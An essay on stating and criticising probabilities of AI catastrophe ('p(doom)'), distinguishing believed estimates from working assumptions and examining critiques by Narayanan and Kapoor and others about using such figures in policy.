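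A mistake about AI would be harder to notice. The 65,000 was a number of deaths, with no probability attached, and within months people could compare it with the real number. A working probability looks exactly like a credence, and if 10% is too high, people will have no weekly count to check it against. Even a century without a catastrophe would settle little, because it would be quite likely if 10% were right. The government's best estimate would also be much less reliable than a flu forecast, so it should probably be a range.

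### How an assumption becomes an expert estimate

A working probability can come to be reported as a belief when several writers each change a few words. Suppose the manager's company writes in its annual report that it plans on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe before 2050. A trade association summarises several such reports by saying that companies put the chance at 10%. A newspaper cites the association and writes that industry experts estimate 10%. A researcher adds the newspaper's figure to a list of expert estimates. The following year the manager finds the list and takes it as evidence that experts agree with her, although nobody in the chain believed the chance was 10%.

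The list also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose it contains a survey that found 10%, three reports that repeat the survey's figure, and a sceptic's independent estimate of 1%. The average of the five entries is 8.2%, but it would be 5.5% if the researcher counted the survey only once.

Growiec and Prettner's economic model uses 1% to represent Yann LeCun's view, although he had put his own estimate below 0.01% in 2024. The figure is close enough for their argument, but a reader who cited the model for LeCun's opinion would attribute to him a probability at least a hundred times his own, and others could then repeat the error.

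Language models may add to the problem. The models behind the AIRO forecasts search the web, so they could find the newspaper's "experts estimate 10%" and raise or lower their forecast because of it. That forecast would then be published as a new estimate, which people could also cite.

Writers can prevent most of this by copying the verb along with the number, and by checking the original before they change "assume" to "estimate". They should also copy the event that the number refers to. In successive sentences, Axios gives Hinton's figure for human extinction, Elon Musk's for "the risk", and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without human extinction.

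### Wording that keeps the label

A clear statement names the event and the period, gives the range the speaker considers plausible, and says whether she believes the figure or is only using it. If she is only using it, she should say what for. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the events and the period clear in two figures he gave in 2023, which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. He estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same period.

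The same page points out that some speakers give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it could but won't. If listeners assume that everyone means the first, they may give up, and the prediction could help bring about the catastrophe. A speaker can avoid this by saying how she assumes the world will respond, especially when her audience includes people who could change that response.

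These examples use figures from the invented cases in earlier sections, with dates and events added where needed.

| Speaker | What she could say |
|---|---|
| Researcher, giving her credence | "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2050 if governments do no more than they do now. I could be persuaded of anything from 3 to 25%, and I'm not speaking for my employer." |
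| Manager, explaining a budget | "We think the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 is somewhere between 1 and 20%. To set next year's security budget we needed one figure and used 10%, which is not our forecast." |
| Analyst, reporting on a bill | "We assume a 10% chance that AI will kill most people by 2050 if the bill fails. We haven't estimated that chance ourselves, but the bill is worth passing at anything above 3%." |
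| Regulator, hiring inspectors | "Our best estimate of next year's risk is about 10%, and it could be anywhere from 1 to 20%. We are hiring enough teams for 18%, because a missing team costs nine times as much as a spare one." |

The manager and the regulator both state the belief first, so anyone who quotes only the opening words will still be quoting a belief. If there is room for only a few words, "we're planning on 10%" is better than "the risk is 10%" and just as short.

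Hinton could have clarified his two figures in the same way. If he believed the lower range, he could have said, "Judging by the arguments alone, I'd put the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years above 50%, but other people's opinions have persuaded me that it is 10 to 20%." If he had only adopted it for public use, he could have said, "I think the chance is above 50%, but in interviews I use 10 to 20%, because that is closer to what most people I know would say."

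## Judging a probability that someone else is using

Suppose the manager tells a meeting that her department is planning on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, and three people object. The finance director says there is no evidence for 10%. An engineer says 10% is too low for deciding which security warnings can wait until Monday. An old friend says anybody who really put the chance at 10% would have left the company. The finance director is right, but the manager chose the figure for a budget and never claimed that the evidence pointed to 10%. The engineer's objection is more useful, because she didn't choose the figure for decisions about security warnings. The friend is judging her career by a number she adopted for her budget.

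### What to ask first

A critic should first find out what event the figure refers to, and by what date. She can then ask whether the speaker believes the figure or has accepted it, what decision it is being used for, and whether a different value would change that decision. Some speakers neither believe the figure nor use it to decide anything. For example, a researcher who wrote 10% on a survey because the form asked for a number may not have thought about it before or since.

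Suppose a minister defends two measures using a working probability of 10% that AI will kill most people by 2050. Her department counts such a catastrophe as 100 points of harm. A rule that companies must report AI accidents would do 0.1 points of harm and remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is *p*, the rule prevents 10*p* points of expected harm, so it is justified when *p* is above 1%. A licensing law would do 2 points of harm and remove a quarter of the risk. It prevents 25*p* points of expected harm, so it is justified when *p* is above 8%. A critic who thinks the right figure is 3% should support the rule and oppose the law. Objecting only that the minister made up the 10% doesn't show that either measure is a mistake.

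| Objection | If the speaker believes the figure | If she has accepted it for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Your evidence doesn't support it" | She should change it | She should keep it within the range her evidence allows, unless she has a special reason |
| "It doesn't suit this decision" | This is no reason to change what she believes | She should choose another figure for this decision |
| "It has left its context" | She can use the same credence everywhere | It may still suit the original decision, but she has to justify it again for the new one |
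| "You don't act on it" | She may not really believe it, but it could still be right | She has only supposed it |
| "You haven't said what event you mean" | Nobody can compare it with the evidence | Nobody can match it to a payoff |

The objection that people don't act on the probabilities they state has become common since the summer of 2026. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, that Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than earlier warnings partly because the public learned that many AI executives have a high p(doom) and still race to build superintelligence. If an executive says he believes the risk is 30%, his racing is some evidence that he doesn't, though he may think the world would be worse off if a rival won. His racing is no evidence that the risk is below 30%. The objection is much stronger if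 his company claims to plan on 30%, because a company that would make the same plans at 1% isn't planning on 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor think most commentators have overlooked the possibility that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and they don't accuse the people giving them of insincerity.

### Estimates with no method behind them

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in 2024, is the most thorough version of the objection about evidence. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, or with a theory. Astronomers use both for asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global famine. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has neither similar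 past events nor a reliable theory. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and even a good record of predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe her unsupported prediction that aliens will land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the track records of two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the exact probability of an event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk. They calculate that the accurate forecaster would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect the error in practice.

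This is too pessimistic because they assume that the two people forecast different sets of events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough under either rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. But nobody has 1,000 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the shortage of similar cases is the stronger part of their argument.

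Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says people are trusting the source rather than the method. She thinks combining many experts' figures only produces another baseless figure. She is right about errors the experts share, but averaging can reduce the others. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when non-technical people hear a p(doom) of 10% from a senior researcher such as Hubinger, they assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting such events.

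Defenders of subjective probability reply that someone can assign a probability without a record of similar cases. A juror can think a defendant is probably guilty even if nobody has committed that exact crime before. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of this view. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can sensibly assign probabilities to unique events. They object that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are unreliable and that governments would be using them to justify costly rules.

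Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for events of this kind can be useful to governments. The forum's automatic summary of the piece mentions that forecasts let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that, since they support forecasting AI milestones. Their 2026 restatement, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adds that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI and finds the work extremely valuable. The two sides therefore differ mainly about extinction, where records of past accuracy help least.

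Even a very rough estimate can be useful. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that these estimates are at best right to within a factor of ten, so almost any figure could mean anything from 0 to 100%. Isaac King, the post's author, replied that the factor should apply on a scale closer to odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so ten times lower is 1 to 90, or about 1%, and ten times higher is 10 to 9, or about 53%. An estimate that rough is enough to support the minister's reporting rule, which is worth having throughout that range, but not her licensing law.

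If someone convinces the minister that the evidence is very poor, she has a reason to widen her range, but she is as free as before to accept 10% as her planning figure. Because the evidence now limits her choice less, her other reasons for choosing 10% have to be better.

### The wrong event

Narayanan and Kapoor report that in 2024, over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but denied that it made artificial general intelligence a global priority, because the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which was the wrong event on which to base that policy.

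An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes a similar complaint about extinction. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims, want people to examine how a catastrophe could happen and the assumptions behind any estimate. They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, but a planner who used only the probability of extinction would leave it out.

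The best reply is that a planner can use a separate figure for each event. Someone who cares about everyone who might live in the future has a reason to treat extinction separately, since survivors of a war can rebuild. Examining the routes is also compatible with giving a probability. A critic who thinks *My P(doom) is 17.42%* is wrong about how hard it will be to align superintelligence can change that one input and recalculate the total.

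The essay is less convincing when it points out that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. That is a good reason for a low estimate of the danger from those models, but people who give 10% for the next decade are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built yet.

Critics can themselves misstate the event a probability refers to. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" and then describes it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. A critic who asks Hubinger for evidence about 2030 is asking him to defend a claim he didn't make.

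### Objections to saying the number aloud

King defends subjective probabilities, and his own objection to p(doom) is that it is bad rhetoric. He argues that most people find it odd to attach a percentage to an opinion and also find the idea of extinction by AI odd, so they reject both when they hear them together. Campaigners persuaded the public to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously without relying on specific numbers. *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends first getting people used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party, and telling general audiences simply that AI is risky.

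A commenter replied that saying "it's risky" invites the answer that all technologies are risky and we are still here, which is hard to rebut without talking about probabilities. King said that at least the other side would then have been the one to bring them up. The economist Noah Smith, whose own estimate had risen tenfold, supported King's view in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, where he told Shapira that AI safety campaigners had achieved nothing in Washington because they talked to officials as if they were on an internet forum. On the other hand, a bare "10%" got enormous attention in September 2026, which shows that the number can spread, though not that it can change policy.

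The risk is the same whichever side is right. A researcher could decide never to mention her 10% in public and still believe it, and the manager could keep using hers for the budget.

Harford says such forecasts are used for small talk, attracting attention, building a reputation and, sometimes, making better decisions. He also retells a story about Louis XI of France, whose astrologer correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king decided to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him when he himself would die. The astrologer survived by answering that he would die three days before the king.

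Louis didn't need to believe the prediction. He gave up very little by sparing the man, and killing him would have meant his own death if the prediction was true, so even a tiny probability was enough. A critic who checked only whether a different probability would change the king's decision would have found that 1% and 50% led to the same choice. That check isn't enough when someone can influence a decision by threatening a large enough loss. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about people who treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because multiplying that loss by any probability, however small, gives a huge expected loss.

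A critic should ask who gains from the figure, and whether that person would give the same one if it cost them money. This applies to a safety charity that uses a high figure to raise funds and to a company that uses a low one to avoid regulation. A motive is a reason to check the figure carefully, but it can't show that the figure is wrong.

### Does the number explain the disagreement?

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, defends asking people for their p(doom) because he thinks the answer explains much of what they say about policy. He says over a third of his guests either dispute the question or give an answer far below 10%. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball gave less than 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this gap explains their policy differences well.

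It probably accounts for some of them, but both the number and the policy could come from a wider outlook. In Hyperdimensional's *2023*, Ball explains why he isn't a "doomer". He says that ideas he formed in 2023 led him to oppose some of the American government's recent actions against the AI industry, and that those actions confirmed his earlier fears. Someone with fears like these could oppose strict AI laws even if they put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Robins told Shapira that much the same policies made sense to him at quite different probabilities.

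Shapira could test his claim by asking each guest what policies they would support if they accepted the other's probability of catastrophe. If Tegmark and Ball would then swap positions, the difference in probability explains their disagreement, but if they would hardly change their positions, they should be arguing about something else.

### Granting a number for the sake of argument

Suppose a campaigner for an AI treaty puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.5%. Adopting the treaty would mean a loss of 1 point, and a catastrophe a loss of 100. The campaigner expects the treaty to halve the risk, and the sceptic expects it to reduce the risk by only a twentieth.

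| | Treaty halves the risk | Treaty removes a twentieth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% | Worth 5 points | Worth 0.5 points |
| Risk of 0.5% | Worth 0.25 points | Worth 0.025 points |

The sceptic can accept the campaigner's 10% for the sake of argument and say that the treaty still isn't worth having unless it removes more than a tenth of the risk. This is useful because they can then stop arguing about the 10% and argue about how well treaties work, which both can study. The campaigner can likewise grant that the treaty would remove only a twentieth of the risk. It would then be worth having only if the risk were above 20%, and her own estimate is 10%.

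The 10% figure is no more likely to be true because the sceptic accepted it. He also hasn't shown that the treaty is a bad idea, because his conclusion depends on his own estimate of how well it would work, which the campaigner hasn't accepted. The campaigner would be wrong to tell an audience that "even the sceptics accept 10%", because he accepted it only for that argument.

Another use is to test whether someone's opinions are consistent. A person who says the risk is 10%, agrees that the reporting rule would remove a tenth of it for 0.1 points, and still opposes the rule has to change one of these opinions or name a downside that the calculation leaves out. The argument doesn't determine which opinion she should change, and she may decide that 10% was never her real estimate.

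If the sceptic's figure is 0.5% because he expects AI to remain fairly weak, he can't grant 10% without changing other assumptions too. A world with a 10% risk probably contains far more powerful AI, which would also bring larger benefits, so the loss from a treaty that slowed it down might be 4 points instead of 1. At 4 points, even the campaigner's treaty is only just worth having. The sceptic should say which of his reasons for the low figure he is dropping.

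### Retreating to "just an assumption"

A campaigner says on the radio that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2050. When a professor writes to ask for the evidence, he replies that 10% is just a working assumption. The following week he repeats the claim unchanged on another programme. His listeners trust the figure because he states it as a fact, but he avoids defending it to the professor by calling it an assumption. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel called this kind of switch a motte-and-bailey, after the castles whose defenders lived in an open yard and ran up to a fortified mound when attacked.

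Sceptics also make strong claims and then defend weaker ones. A columnist might write that AI can't wipe us out and, when a reader asks how he knows, reply that he only meant governments should plan for more likely problems first. That is a reasonable opinion about priorities, but his article claimed something much stronger, and most of its readers won't see his reply.

In either case, a critic can take the speaker at his word that 10% is an assumption and ask what it is for, whether the plan would be different at 2%, and whether he will say "we assume" the next time he is on the radio. The columnist can answer the same questions about his own assumption. Someone who was using the figure to make a decision will find them easy to answer.

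People sometimes have honest reasons for changing how they describe a probability. A speaker may realise only when questioned that she borrowed the figure and never had a view of her own. She should then tell the audience that heard the original claim, as well as the person who questioned it.

Listeners can take a rough opinion as firmer than it was, even when nobody is being evasive. In their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't think forecasters intend to mislead, but they worry that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears of their own. Their original essay mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

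### Zero as a working probability

An analyst who leaves AI catastrophe out of a cost-benefit model gets the same total as one who includes it at 0%. Many people who refuse to give a probability are in effect using 0% in this way. They may have good reasons, but they should be able to state them, just as somebody who uses 10% should.

Planning on a probability of zero is often sensible. Everyone ignores countless unlikely dangers, and ignoring this one does no harm when the decision would be the same either way, as with the pension. Someone who spends nothing on the risk may not be planning on zero. A finance minister who puts the risk at 5%, but thinks no available measure would reduce it, should also spend nothing. A critic can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the person would buy a cheap safeguard that was certain to work. Only someone planning on a probability close to zero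 would refuse it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe governments that seem to have done something like this with pandemics. A 2019 report, published before COVID-19, warned of a very real threat of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that preparing properly would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since 2009. A disease that killed 50 million people would kill about one person in 160. American agencies value a life at $10 million on average. At that value, paying $2 a year is worthwhile for a person if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 0.003 percentage points. Governments didn't publish an argument that the benefit was smaller than that. They did so little because voters reward relief more than preparation.

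Some sceptics defend a probability of zero. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator (not the computer scientist), told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that his probability is "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market with many players will stop any single AI from taking over. This is a reason for a low probability, but markets sometimes fail, and an argument that could be wrong can't justify exactly zero. New evidence also can't raise a credence of zero, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. He adds that most of humanity doesn't believe in doom by 2050, but someone can disbelieve in it and still give it a 10% probability.

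He gives a 5% chance that silicon will replace every human body by 2050. Some people would call that doom, so comparing his zero with another estimate requires knowing which outcomes he counts as doom.

More often, sceptics treat zero as the default that remains once they have criticised every other figure. *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts that come with low confidence. But a legislator who dismisses a forecast of 10% has no forecast and still has to vote. Zero needs its own support, and it isn't automatically the cautious choice. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much.

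In the discussion on AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked Narayanan and Kapoor how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, as they had written, if nobody can estimate that risk. They had also recommended policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A halt to AI development would never pass a test that requires a policy to help even if the risk is negligible, so someone who applies that test to every proposal is in effect treating the risk as negligible whenever the decision depends on it.

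### Figures that bind other people

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the low end out of concern for freedom. They point out that somebody offering odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, but a policymaker who acts on a forecast does, because a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would ask for more justification when a policy imposes a heavy burden, and more still when that burden falls on a few, as it would if a government restricted the release of open AI models. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts. They also say that people calling for restrictions have more to prove, since they rely on high estimates and should have to answer the suspicion that those estimates are inflated.

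This gives the minister a reason to treat her two measures differently. A firm that puts the risk at only 2% should still agree that the reporting rule is worth having. The licensing law requires the same firm to give something up because of a figure it has good grounds to reject. For that law, she would need evidence that the risk is above 8%, or some other reason the firm could accept.

The minister may seem able to answer the objection by saying that she is only planning on the 10% and doesn't believe it. States sometimes bind people by premises that nobody has to believe. A court presumes a defendant innocent, even if everyone in the room doubts it, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The minister could similarly say that the evidence allows anything from 1 to 20%, that preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much, and that the law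 reflects this. Citizens could agree with her reasoning without agreeing on a probability.

But if calling a belief an assumption were enough, a government could impose any controversial belief that way, including a religion's belief about the punishment of sinners. The minister's figure therefore has to stay within the range that the public evidence leaves open, and she has to be willing to state her practical reasons in public. The licensing law also restricts the firms, whereas the presumption of innocence protects the person it applies to. That is a reason to require more of the law, such as an expiry date after a few years unless parliament renews it.

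The exemption for companies looks too generous. A graduate who plans her career on the wrong figure mostly harms herself, and a charity's donors can give elsewhere. If an AI company releases a dangerous system because its figure was too low, it harms people who had no say in that figure. The dividing line should depend on whether the people who would suffer from a mistake had any choice. By that standard, the company owes the public an explanation of its working probability, even if no law requires one or the figure is zero.

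A government that does nothing also exposes people to whatever risk there is. A minister who decides against the licensing law should therefore be ready to say what she assumed about the risk, so that voters who would have assumed something else can challenge her. Those who want restrictions still have to justify them, because a law takes away a definite freedom to guard against an uncertain harm.
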